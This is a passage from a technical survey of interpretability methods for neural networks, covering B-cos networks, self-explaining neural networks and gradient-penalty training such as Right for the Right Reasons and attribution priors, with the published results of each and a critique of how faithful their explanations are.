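and its output is w(x)ᵀx. For the badly aligned unit with B = 2, they are (0.6, 0), and the contributions of the two features are 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0. Stacking the dynamic weights of all the units in layer l gives a matrix W̃ₗ(aₗ), where aₗ is the input to that layer. A network of L layers then computes

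f(x) = W̃_L(a_L) · … · W̃₂(a₂) · W̃₁(x) · x = W(x)x

Multiplying the matrices together gives one matrix W(x) for the whole network. The row for a class holds one weight for each input value, and multiplying each weight by its input value gives contributions that add up to the class's logit. Stopping the calculation at an earlier layer explains a hidden unit in the same way.

Böhle and colleagues argue that training should make these rows resemble the image. A B-cos unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when its weights align perfectly with that input. The network reaches its maximum only if every unit does. They train the network with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and rewards a large positive logit for the correct class. To produce that logit, the network has to align its weights with patterns typical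 of the class.

This loss also rules out the softmax argument, because each class's probability depends only on its own logit. Adding the same g(x) to every logit therefore changes all the probabilities and usually the loss.

B-cos networks take in six colour channels instead of three, adding 1 − r, 1 − g and 1 − b to each pixel's red, green and blue values (r, g, b). A black pixel is then (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), so it can contribute to the output, which deals with the earlier problem of the black ball. The ratio between a channel and its complement also identifies the colour, so Böhle and colleagues can display a row of W(x) as a colour picture. In their examples, the rows for the predicted class look recognisably like the object.

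### The backward pass is not the true gradient

W(x) is the input gradient in a bias-free ReLU network but not in a B-cos network. Each ReLU multiplies its value by 0 or 1, and a tiny change of input leaves that factor the same. In a B-cos unit, the factor |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) changes continuously with the input, and an ordinary derivative includes that change. In the badly aligned unit above, raising the second feature would turn the input further away from the weights and lower the output, even though the feature's dynamic weight is zero.

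To get W(x) from a backward pass, software has to treat the scaling factors as constants, which programmers call detaching them or applying a stop-gradient. Each layer is then a fixed matrix, and back-propagation multiplies the matrices together as in the formula for W(x). Böhle and colleagues therefore say that they optimise their networks to be explainable under "this particular form of backpropagation", and they test the ordinary gradient and ordinary gradient times input on the same networks as separate methods.

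Completeness alone can't justify the stop-gradient. Doubling the input of a B-cos unit leaves its cosine unchanged and doubles its output, so by Euler's theorem the true gradient times input also adds up to the output. Layer normalisation, by contrast, subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling the values doesn't change the result. The true gradient times input therefore adds up to zero across such a layer. If software holds the standard deviation constant, the contributions add up to the layer's output again.

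Böhle and colleagues rely on this in their later networks, where they treat the division as one more dynamic weight. They do the same with attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of an image. Attention takes averages with weights that depend on the input, so these weights too can be treated as constants in the backward pass.

The view that architecture can make the gradient the explanation is therefore literally true of CAM and bias-free ReLU networks. In a B-cos network, the explanation is a modified gradient. Its advantage is that it uses the weights the network applied to the input being explained, but it is a less direct measure of how the output would change if the input changed.

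### Accuracy and localisation

Böhle and colleagues measure the quality of an explanation with the grid pointing game. For each network, they build 500 three-by-three grids of images that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence, with each image in a grid from a different class. For each class in a grid, they compute the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell. An attribution spread evenly over the grid would score 11 per cent.

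Raising the exponent B improved this localisation score but lowered accuracy in the original experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Accuracy was 93.8 per cent with B = 1.25, 93.2 per cent with B = 2 and 92.4 per cent with B = 2.5.

On ImageNet, the first B-cos version of VGG-11 was 0.6 points more accurate than the ordinary network, while the B-cos versions of three other architectures were 1.1 to 1.9 points less accurate. With longer training, the B-cos DenseNet-121 matched the ordinary network's 74.4 per cent. But these B-cos networks replaced each ordinary unit with two and passed on the larger output, so the B-cos DenseNet had 15.8 million parameters, compared with 7.9 million in the ordinary one. A B-cos DenseNet of about the original size reached 73.2 per cent. B-cos networks were also up to 60 per cent slower to train and run.

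The 2023 networks dropped the doubled units and brought back normalisation layers, but without biases. Under a standard training schedule, their convolutional versions were between 0.2 and 2.0 points less accurate than ordinary networks. Some newer designs lost more accuracy. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, lost 5.0 points under a longer schedule, though Böhle and colleagues note that its designers had tuned that schedule for the ordinary version. The smallest vision transformer lost 10.3 points, while the larger ones lost less than 1 point, except one that gained 0.3.

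The localisation scores were much higher than those of integrated gradients, both on the same B-cos networks and on ordinary ones:

| Network | B-cos contributions | Integrated gradients on the B-cos network | Integrated gradients on the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 85.6% | 59.2% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.1% | 50.9% | 23.0% |

The comparison within one network is more informative because it holds the model fixed and changes only the explanation. The gap between the last two columns shows that the B-cos architecture also improves a general-purpose method, so it has changed the network and not just how it is explained.

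However, the game is a limited test of faithfulness because it assumes that all the evidence for a class lies in that class's cell. If a network took some evidence for "gazelle" from a neighbouring picture, an accurate explanation would score lower for including it. Grad-CAM scores well even though it covers only the last part of the network, so a high score doesn't prove that an explanation accounts for the whole computation.

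Explanations of the vision transformers in terms of the image alone are also incomplete. The designers add a learned vector to each image patch to encode its position, and these vectors contribute to the output but aren't part of the image. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave the design of a transformer without the extra bias to later work.

### Biases that come back

Böhle and colleagues also tested the effect of ordinary biases by training small B-cos networks on CIFAR-10 with the biases left in their normalisation layers. With batch normalisation, the most common type in image classifiers, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two highest logits. W(x) would therefore have missed the main reason that the network ranked its first choice above its second. With layer normalisation the biases mattered little, so the size of the remainder depends heavily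 on the network's design.

Removing the bias parameters didn't always remove the behaviour. Some of the ImageNet networks learned to use the edge of the picture, which every photograph has, as a substitute for them. They relied on the edge to raise the logits of all the classes, and on features of the object to lower the logits of the wrong ones. The contributions reflected this correctly, so the heatmaps highlighted the edges of every image. When Böhle and colleagues subtracted the average logit, the part common to all the classes cancelled and the object reappeared in the heatmaps.

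The common part is an example of the function g(x) in the softmax argument, except that the network learned it during training, whereas the softmax argument adds it afterwards. Binary cross-entropy is sensitive to such a term but did not prevent it, because the network could compensate with negative contributions. Böhle and colleagues fixed this by raising the target for each wrong class from 0 to 1/C, where C is the number of classes, so that the network no longer gained by pushing those logits far below zero. The heatmaps then concentrated on the objects. The architecture therefore also depended on the training objective to produce explanations that people could use.

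### Converting trained networks

Arya and colleagues show that a large B-cos network doesn't always have to be trained from scratch, which takes a lot of compute. A ReLU network is already close to a B-cos network with B = 1 and added biases, so they convert an existing one. To accept six colour channels, they halve each weight in the first layer and add a second copy with the sign reversed, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. They keep the ReLUs but set B to 2 and the biases to zero. This changes the outputs, so they train the network further to recover its accuracy.

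Averaged over twelve architectures, the converted networks were 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch and reached the same accuracy 5.2 times faster. Arya and colleagues also report that the converted networks beat the ordinary ones they started from in five cases out of twelve. That comparison favours the converted networks, which had twice as much training. In an appendix, Arya and colleagues gave the ordinary networks the same extra training, and then only two of the twelve converted networks came out ahead, ResNet-18 by 0.5 points and DenseNet-121 by 0.2. Some of their ImageNet results, in per cent, are:

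| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Ordinary with the same extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| ResNet-50, first release | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| ResNet-50, second release | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| Smallest vision transformer | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 72.1 |

The third row shows that converting a strong network can noticeably lower its accuracy. The second release of ResNet-50, which was trained for longer and with a more elaborate procedure, lost 3.6 points when converted. Most of that loss seems to come from the further training, which lowered the unconverted network's accuracy by 3.2 points.

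Conversion also lets researchers change one ingredient at a time, and changing the exponent B had a large effect. A converted ResNet-18 scored 33.8 per cent in the grid pointing game with B = 1, which makes it essentially a bias-free ReLU network, and 87.4 per cent with B = 2. DenseNet-121 went from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent. Accuracy rose slightly in both cases. The contributions are complete with either exponent, so completeness can't explain the improvement, and alignment is the likely cause.

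The effect of the biases varied. Leaving them in a converted ResNet-18 cut its score from 87.4 to 46.8 per cent, but in one version of ResNet-50 they made almost no difference (92.6 per cent with biases, 92.7 without). Batch normalisation can also act as a bias, even in a layer with no bias parameter, because it subtracts a stored average. When Arya and colleagues put this subtraction back into ResNet-18, the score dropped to 28.8 per cent, while accuracy fell by only half a point.

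The order of the last two steps, averaging the feature maps and weighting them, also mattered. CAM depends on either order giving the same result, which is no longer true with a B-cos last layer because the layer isn't linear. Averaging first gave the same accuracy as averaging last but lowered the localisation score by 23 points.

The converted networks localise as well as the originals, even though the lengths of their weights are unrestricted. This complicates the original account of why B-cos weights align, which relies on the fixed length of ŵ to limit each unit's output. Arya and colleagues explain that a batch normalisation layer rescales whatever it receives, so the length of the preceding weights makes no difference. But such a layer can also amplify the small output of a badly aligned unit, so the limit no longer forces the network to align its weights. The experiments still support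 the claim that raising B improves alignment, and more strongly than the proof does.

Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text and can therefore classify images into categories described in words. One converted version, which they trained on ImageNet pictures, classified 59 per cent of ImageNet images correctly without further training on the labels, compared with 60 per cent for the original. On a test of car models, accuracy fell from 54 to 37 per cent. Explanations of the model's actual output, which pools information from the whole image, were diffuse. The explanations were much sharper for a different quantity, which gives more weight to the parts of the image that best match the text. The sharper explanations help locate objects, but they explain that quantity rather than CLIP's score.

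Wang, Rao and colleagues applied the conversion to pre-trained language models in *B-cos LM* (2025). In *B-cos GNNs* (2026), Groß, Solanki and Wolf describe their graph neural networks as competitive and strongly interpretable, with the same trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as in vision.

### Graph networks

Groß and colleagues extend B-cos units to graph neural networks, which work on data such as molecules, where the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In each layer, a node adds up the features of its neighbours and passes the total through a small network. The addition is already linear, so if the small network consists of B-cos units, the output is again W(x)x, and a single backward pass gives the contribution of every feature of every node.

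They compare the contributions with three other methods. The first is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. The second, GNNExplainer, optimises a mask over the graph separately for each prediction to find the edges that matter most. The third, GSAT, is not post-hoc, because it trains the network together with a mechanism that selects the relevant parts of the graph.

In all three test datasets, the nodes that a correct explanation should identify are known. The first dataset consists of random graphs that each contain a five-node "house" or "cycle", and the network has to classify each graph by which one it contains. The second consists of molecules containing a benzene ring with two halogen atoms, and the class depends on the type of halogen and the atoms' positions on the ring. The third consists of handwritten digits cut into small patches. If the correct explanation has k nodes,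 Groß and colleagues take the k highest-ranked nodes and divide the number of nodes in both sets by the number in at least one, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Method | House or cycle | Molecules | Digits | Time per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 316 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 71 ms |
| GSAT | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.4 ms |
| B-cos contributions | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 1.2 ms |

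The B-cos networks classified the first two datasets perfectly and outperformed the ordinary network on the digits, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false positives and false negatives) of 0.93 compared with 0.86. They did worse on two sets of real molecules without known explanations, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.80 for activity against lung cancer cells and 0.73 compared with 0.79 for inhibition of HIV.

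Groß and colleagues ran integrated gradients and GNNExplainer on an ordinary ReLU network, not on the B-cos network. The B-cos scores could therefore be higher because the contributions describe their network better, or because the B-cos network relies more strictly on the house or the ring. Running integrated gradients on the B-cos network, as Böhle and colleagues did for images, would have helped separate these two effects. The GSAT results are also uncertain, since Groß and colleagues could not reproduce the accuracy its inventors reported.

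Groß and colleagues say that agreement with the known answer measures plausibility, not faithfulness. They hold that B-cos networks are faithful by construction, because the contributions add up exactly to the prediction. This claim needs qualifying for the molecules, where the method has its highest score, because the network also adds the type of each chemical bond to the features of the neighbouring atoms. They acknowledge that this addition acts as a bias and that their maps give no credit to the bonds. The atoms' contributions therefore may not add up exactly to the prediction, as with the bias of −1 in the ReLU example.

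## The view that training can make the gradient the explanation

The heatmaps of B-cos networks depended partly on the training targets. Developers can also put the input gradient directly into the training loss. One term of the loss measures prediction error, as usual, and another, called a gradient penalty, measures how far the gradient is from having some property the developer wants. The penalty makes training slower because the software has to compute the input gradient and then how that gradient depends on the weights.

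### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from linear regression and let the coefficients vary with the input. Their models, known as SENNs, compute

f(x) = θ(x) · h(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x)

Here h(x) is a short list of features, called concepts, that a person can understand, and θ(x) gives each concept a coefficient. A neural network computes θ(x) from the input. The concepts can be the raw inputs, or a second network can learn them. On handwritten digits, for example, one learned concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes. The explanation of a prediction is the list of concepts with their values and coefficients.

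This form alone guarantees very little. With the raw inputs as concepts, the product x₁x₂ can have the coefficients (x₂, 0), (0, x₁) or (x₂/2, x₁/2), and all of them compute it exactly. At the input (2, 3) they credit the whole output of 6 to the first feature, the whole of it to the second, or 3 to each. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that a model of this form, without further constraints, is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They want the coefficients to work as they do in a regression, at least near each input, so that they correctly predict how the output responds to a small change. To encourage this, they add a penalty to the loss:

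‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

Jₕ is the Jacobian of h, the table of partial derivatives of every concept with respect to every input. The product rule shows what the penalty measures:

∂f/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ θᵢ · ∂hᵢ/∂xⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ · ∂θᵢ/∂xⱼ

The first sum is the derivative that f would have if the coefficients were constants, and it is also entry j of θᵀJₕ. Subtracting it leaves the second sum:

∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x) = Σᵢ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)

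The penalty is therefore the size of the part of the gradient that comes from θ changing with x. When the penalty is zero, the output responds to a tiny change in the input exactly as if θ were fixed. If the concepts are the raw inputs, then Jₕ is the identity matrix and a zero penalty means θ(x) equals the input gradient.

For the product at (2, 3), the gradient is (3, 2). The coefficients (3, 0) leave a remainder of (0, 2), so the penalty is 2. The even split (1.5, 1) leaves a remainder of (1.5, 1), so the penalty is about 1.8. No coefficients can bring the penalty to zero here, because they would have to equal the gradient, and gradient times input adds up to 12 for this function, not 6. A strong penalty therefore pushes the network towards functions for which gradient times input is complete, as well as choosing among explanations of a given function.

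Bias-free ReLU networks meet this condition exactly, with their dynamic weights W(x) as θ(x), but B-cos networks don't. The badly aligned unit from the last section, with B = 2 and the input (3, 4), has dynamic weights (0.6, 0) but a true gradient of (0.984, −0.288), which gives a penalty of 0.48. Training with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's penalty shrinks this gap, while the stop-gradient in a B-cos network leaves it in place.

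The coefficients can change even where the penalty is zero, because changes in different coefficients can cancel in the sum. For example, the length of the vector (x₁, x₂) has zero penalty everywhere except at the origin. At (3, 4) the length is 5 and the coefficients, given by its gradient, are (0.6, 0.8), so the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2. At (4, 3) the coefficients are (0.8, 0.6). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want similar inputs to have similar explanations, but they present the penalty only as a proxy for that goal and measure stability separately.

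### What the penalty did to stability and accuracy

Their measure is the worst case near a given input x. Among the neighbouring inputs x′, they look for the one that maximises

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

A low value means the explanation changes slowly. They tested SENNs on small images (the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10), on standard tabular datasets such as breast cancer records, and on COMPAS, a dataset of defendants and their reoffending scores from a commercial program. On the breast cancer and COMPAS data, they report a trade-off between stability and accuracy as the penalty grows, although accuracy was often higher with some penalty than with none. On MNIST, accuracy was 99.11 per cent without the penalty and 98.7 per cent at the strongest setting. A SENN reached 82.02 per cent on COMPAS, compared with 78.54 per cent for logistic regression. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.56 per cent,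 which they consider normal for a network of that size, but Böhle and colleagues' B-cos networks later exceeded 92 per cent.

SENNs were also much more stable than the post-hoc methods in the comparison, which included integrated gradients, gradient times input and LIME, a method that fits a linear model to a network's outputs on altered copies of one input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could use gradient ascent to search for the nearby input where a SENN's explanation was least stable. For the other methods, they used a search limited to 200 evaluations, or 40 for LIME. This weaker search favoured the post-hoc methods, because it was likely to miss their worst cases. But doubling every number in an explanation also doubles the measured instability, so some of the gap may come from the scale of the numbers.

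Their test of faithfulness is less informative. They remove a concept by setting its coefficient to zero, then check whether the drop in the predicted probability matches the concept's relevance. In a model that adds up the terms θᵢhᵢ, zeroing the coefficient subtracts exactly θᵢhᵢ from the class score, regardless of the penalty's effect. Removing the concept from the input would also change the other coefficients, because the network computes all of them from that input.

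The penalty is hard to apply to large images. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *C-SENN*, attribute this to the size of the Jacobian and of the decoder, an extra network that reconstructs the image from the concepts. They say the original method can't handle anything larger than MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their variants apply the penalty at an intermediate layer of an object detector instead of at the pixels. By the chain rule, the remainder at the pixels is the remainder at that layer multiplied by the Jacobian of the layers below. It is therefore zero at the pixels if it is zero at that layer, but a small remainder at the layer may be larger at the pixels.

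On photographs taken from cars, C-SENN predicted the possible driving actions with an average F1 score of 0.618, compared with 0.539 for an earlier variant and 0.367 for a network without concepts. Its concepts had little correlation with the 21 that human annotators had labelled, such as a green light or good visibility. Sawada and Nakamura drew Grad-CAM maps to find out what the concepts responded to. So although the coefficients are part of the model, a reader still needs a post-hoc method to understand the concepts they multiply.

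Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, call SENN a pioneering study. It is their only representative example of a gradient-based constraint, while they list ten models that use attention. Later designers seem to have mostly preferred other constraints. But Ji and colleagues agree with the original argument for having a constraint, and warn that giving a network a separate part to compute contributions doesn't guarantee meaningful attributions.

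### Right for the Right Reasons

A SENN has a special form, but a gradient penalty can also go into the loss of an ordinary classifier. Drucker and Le Cun did this in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use it to stop a classifier from relying on features that people know to be irrelevant. An annotator marks these features for each training example n by setting A[n,d] to 1 for an irrelevant feature d and to 0 otherwise:

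loss = −Σₙₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ,d (A[n,d] · ∂/∂x[n,d] Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ wᵢ²

The first term is the cross-entropy, where yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second penalises the gradient at the marked features, and the third is a standard penalty on large weights w. Ross and colleagues shrink the gradient at irrelevant features instead of enlarging it at relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient at a relevant feature should be, and it should often be small far from the decision boundary.

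The penalty uses log-probabilities, so adding the same arbitrary g(x) to every logit doesn't affect it. Its strength varies with the classifier's confidence. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the gradient inside the penalty is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. This factor is zero at p = ½, where the classifier is undecided, and its magnitude approaches 1 as the classifier becomes more confident.

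Ross and colleagues tested the method on data with planted shortcuts. In Decoy MNIST, each image has a grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on the training images but only 55 per cent on the test images. Penalising the gradient at the squares raised test accuracy to about 96 per cent, the same level the network reached on normal MNIST.

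Another dataset combined measurements of flowers with unrelated measurements of tumours, so that either set could predict the class. Ordinary networks averaged 92 per cent accuracy on the test data, and 81 per cent after Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements. Networks trained with a penalty on their gradients for the flower measurements were almost equally accurate with or without those measurements. These tests are strong evidence that the penalty changed what the networks computed, because they measure how the networks behave when the data changes, without relying on the gradient.

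In a third experiment, small coloured images could be classified by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Networks always learned the corner rule until Ross and colleagues penalised gradients in the corners, after which they learned the top-row rule. The switch required annotations for about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every training step included annotated images. At intermediate settings the networks used a mixture of the two rules, so the penalty can be only partly effective.

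Choosing λ₁ is also hard. Researchers usually pick the value with the best accuracy on held-out data, but those data often contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the gradient penalty are about equal. If λ₁ is much too large, the network does no better than guessing.

When there are no annotations, they train a network, identify the features with the largest gradients, and train again with a penalty on large gradients for those features. Each round can produce an accurate classifier that relies on different features (the Rashomon effect), and an expert then chooses among them. On Decoy MNIST, one extra round was enough to recover normal accuracy, but by the last round some networks were using the grey squares again.

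### Attribution priors

A gradient penalty misses features whose effect has saturated, like x in the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), Erion, Janizek and colleagues therefore penalise a complete attribution instead of the plain gradient. They use "attribution prior" to mean any loss term that expresses what someone expects the attributions to look like.

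Integrated gradients would be a natural choice, but it is slow. Erion and colleagues cite an earlier method that took up to 30 times as long as standard training. Their alternative, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over baselines x′ drawn from the training data:

aᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))]

E averages over random x′ and over α between 0 and 1. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), suppose the data contain only the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0), equally often. Integrated gradients gives (3, 3) for the first baseline and (0, 6) for the second, so expected gradients gives (1.5, 4.5). These add up to 6, the output minus its average over the baselines. During training, a single random x′ and α for each example is enough, because the errors average out over many steps.

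Erion and colleagues tried three priors, each of which constrains how attributions relate to one another:

| Data | What the prior rewards | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Similar attributions for neighbouring pixels | More than twice the ordinary network's accuracy under heavy noise |
| Gene activity and drug response in leukaemia | Similar attributions for related genes | Better predictions than the other models tested |
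| Medical records, 100 patients for training | A few large attributions and many near zero | More accurate and sparser models for predicting survival |

The prior made the model more robust to noise but lowered its accuracy on clean photographs from 93 to 85 per cent. Erion and colleagues had allowed accuracy to drop by up to 10 per cent when they chose the strength of the prior. When they allowed a drop of only 1 per cent, robustness improved modestly.

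The leukaemia experiment has the most convincing control. When Erion and colleagues replaced the network of related genes with a random one, the benefit disappeared, so the biological knowledge produced it. Applying the same prior to plain gradients didn't significantly improve on an ordinary network. Gradient penalties also did worse than expected gradients on noisy photographs and on the medical records. Penalising gradients can therefore be enough to remove a planted shortcut, as in Decoy MNIST, but it is a weaker way to impose more complicated expectations. Erion and colleagues also mention a later project that successfully used Ross and colleagues' penalty with people supplying corrections during training.

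Other researchers have trained models to give stable attributions. Chen and colleagues showed in 2019 that a training objective could make integrated gradients more robust while keeping predictions about as robust as before, according to *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022), which develops a related method for medical images.

### Saliency-guided training

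Annotations and expectations about the data both come from people. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, use neither. At each training step, they compute the input gradient, replace the k features with the lowest gradients, and run the altered input x̃ through the network as well. For images and time series, the replacements are random values. The loss is

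cross-entropy + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities are. The gradient decides which features to replace, but the loss doesn't penalise its size. The network has to give nearly the same prediction when the features with low gradients change, so a low gradient should come to mean that a feature matters little.

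For text, Ismail and colleagues removed the words that an explanation ranked highest and measured the fall in the predicted probability. On film reviews, the training increased this fall from 0.200 to 0.240 for plain gradients and from 0.265 to 0.306 for integrated gradients. They also kept only the highest-ranked words, which should preserve the prediction. In that test, the training reduced the fall from 0.042 to 0.013 for plain gradients, but the test closely resembles the training objective.

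The improvement was small on two other language tasks. For sentence pairs where one may imply or contradict the other, keeping only the words with the highest gradients lost 0.387 of the probability after guided training, while keeping random words lost 0.366. Random words also did better on a fact-checking task. Either the words with the highest gradients were not sufficient for the prediction, or, as Ismail and colleagues suggest, the network handles very short fragments of text poorly.

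They also used artificial time series whose informative features they knew. The table gives each method's precision in finding those features minus that of a random ranking, so negative values are worse than random.

| Network | Gradient, ordinary | Gradient, guided | Integrated gradients, ordinary | Integrated gradients, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.106 | 0.168 | 0.233 | 0.291 |
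| Recurrent (LSTM) | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.083 | −0.024 |
| LSTM with attention to inputs | 0.060 | 0.118 | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | −0.062 | 0.061 | 0.044 |

Guided training clearly helped the convolutional network and the LSTM with attention, but it made the transformer's results worse in nine of twelve comparisons across six attribution methods and two measures. This is a serious limitation because transformers are now so widely used, although the networks tested were small and the data artificial.

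Guided training also doubled memory use and roughly tripled the training time on CIFAR-10, from about 47 minutes to 155. Ismail and colleagues are cautious about tests that remove features, because a network may do worse on an altered input simply because the input differs from its training data. The same concern applies to their comparison with ordinary networks, since only the guided networks were trained on altered inputs.

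### Guided attention inference

Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell Me Where to Look*, make Grad-CAM maps part of training. They wanted to use the maps to outline objects in photographs, but an ordinary classifier's maps tend to cover only the most distinctive part of an object. Their method computes the map during training, erases the highlighted region from the image and runs the rest through the network again. An extra term in the loss, the attention mining loss, penalises any score the class still receives. This term is low only if the map covers everything the network could use to recognise the object. If people have outlined some objects by hand, another term penalises the squared difference between the map and the outline.

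The maps became more useful for locating the objects. When Li and colleagues used them to train a separate program that outlines objects, its overlap with the correct outlines rose from 50.7 to 55.3 per cent, and to 60.5 per cent with 1,464 hand-drawn outlines.

The method also changed what the classifier relied on. In the training photographs, boats nearly always appeared on water, and the ordinary classifier had learned to look for water. Li and colleagues collected 50 pictures of boats without water and 50 of water without boats, and measured how often each classifier was right:

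| Test pictures | Ordinary | Mining loss only | With 9 boat outlines | With 78 boat outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats without water | 42% | 48% | 64% | 84% |
| Water without boats | 30% | 62% | 68% | 84% |

The mining loss alone barely helped with boats on land. Li and colleagues explain that it teaches the network to use all the relevant evidence, which in the training photographs includes the water. Separating the boats from the water required the hand-drawn outlines. In another test, the network had to classify which way an industrial camera was facing. An ordinary classifier did no better than chance when the background and viewpoint changed, whereas a network trained with boxes drawn around the important details in 40 of the 700 training images classified every test image correctly.

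*Lesion-Specific Prediction with Discriminator-Based Supervised Guided Attention Module Enabled GANs* (2022) applies the outline term to a network that distinguishes real scans from generated ones, so that the network bases its decision on the areas with multiple sclerosis lesions.

### Were these models designed to be explained?

The argument for calling these gradients intrinsic is that someone decided before training what they should be like. Li and colleagues say they made the attention map "not an afterthought, but a first-class citizen during training". This fits Rudin's distinction between designing an interpretable model and explaining an existing black box, which Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) adopt for their review, *Interpretability and Explainability*. It also fits the wording in Madsen and colleagues' table, which depends on what the developers intended.

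The developers' purpose is a poor criterion for whether a gradient is intrinsic, however. Li and colleagues mainly wanted to outline objects, and Erion and colleagues wanted better predictions. If an annotator marks every feature as irrelevant, Ross and colleagues' loss penalises the whole gradient, much as Drucker and Le Cun did to improve accuracy. Two teams could train identical networks with this loss, one to explain them and the other to improve accuracy, and by that criterion only the first team's gradients would be intrinsic. A better criterion is what the training has made true of the gradient.

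A penalty can't guarantee much, because it only discourages violations and training only applies it at or near the training data. Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, accept that models built to behave like linear classifiers, or regularised to agree with a post-hoc method such as Grad-CAM, belong among those interpretable by design, but describe their explanations as only approximately faithful. A small example shows how a network could evade a gradient penalty. Suppose that a decoy feature d is always 0 or 1 in the training data, and that the network computes

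f(d) = 2·ReLU(d − ¼) − 2·ReLU(d − ¾)

The output is 0 at d = 0 and 1 at d = 1, so it depends entirely on the decoy. But the function is flat at both points, so the gradient penalty is zero for every training example. Expected gradients would detect the decoy because it also samples points between 0 and 1. Saliency-guided training could detect it too, by replacing d with a random value and comparing the predictions. Ross and colleagues' networks evidently didn't learn a function like this on Decoy MNIST, since their accuracy recovered when the shades became random, but the loss would have allowed it.

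A model can be interpretable by design even if training only encourages it to meet a constraint. Marcinkevičs and Vogt include softly falling rule lists among interpretable models. In these lists of if-then rules, the predicted risk should decrease from each rule to the next, but a penalty only discourages exceptions. A reader can see any exception in the finished list, but can't tell from a network's weights where it violates the condition that a gradient penalty encourages. SENNs partly make up for this, because anyone can calculate the remainder ∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x) for a new input and see how far to trust the coefficients there.

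Another problem with training on human annotations is that it can make an explanation more plausible without making it a better account of the prediction. Ross and colleagues call input gradients "necessarily faithful to the model", and the gradient does give the model's local slope however the model was trained. But if the network evades the penalty as in the example above, its heatmap will agree with the annotator while its predictions depend on the decoy. Grad-CAM leaves even more room for this because it explains the score in terms of feature maps, not pixels. A map could highlight only the boat while the features at that position also carry information about the water.

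A heatmap that developers have trained to look right is therefore weak evidence that the model is right. An auditor who uses the same kind of heatmap to look for a shortcut may find nothing even if the network still uses the shortcut. The convincing evidence in these studies comes from changed data, such as random shades and boats on land. The problem is smaller for SENNs, saliency-guided training and the attention mining loss, which don't use a person's opinion about where the evidence should be.

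The gradient is computed the same way whether or not the network was trained with a penalty, but that alone doesn't make it post-hoc, since the same is true of linear regression. Gao and colleagues' test, whether changing the numbers in the explanation changes the output, does separate the methods in this section. Overwriting a coefficient θᵢ in a SENN changes its output, even if the network was trained without a penalty, whereas overwriting the gradient of one of Ross and colleagues' classifiers doesn't, however strong its penalty was. A penalty can make a gradient more informative, but it doesn't make the network use that gradient to compute its output. A SENN's architecture makes it compute its output from the coefficients, and the penalty brings them closer to describing how the output responds to the input.

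## The view that the two categories are badly drawn

A test based on design groups SENNs with gradient-penalised classifiers, because developers may have built both to be explained, but a test based on the path of computation separates them. Some researchers conclude that the categories are badly drawn. They treat the boundary as vague, add new categories, or replace the labels with a definition that states what it covers.

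### Simple models on both sides of the line

At the end of *Methods Overview*, Molnar concedes that his own classification is not entirely neat. For example, he counts logistic regression as interpretable by design, but its coefficients describe the logarithm of the odds, and people often want to know about the probability itself. Interpreting the model in terms of probability requires computing marginal effects, which Molnar regards as a post-hoc method because they also work on other models.

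A marginal effect is a partial derivative, so this is the input gradient under another name. If p is the predicted probability and βₖ is the coefficient of feature k, then

∂p/∂xₖ = p(1 − p)·βₖ

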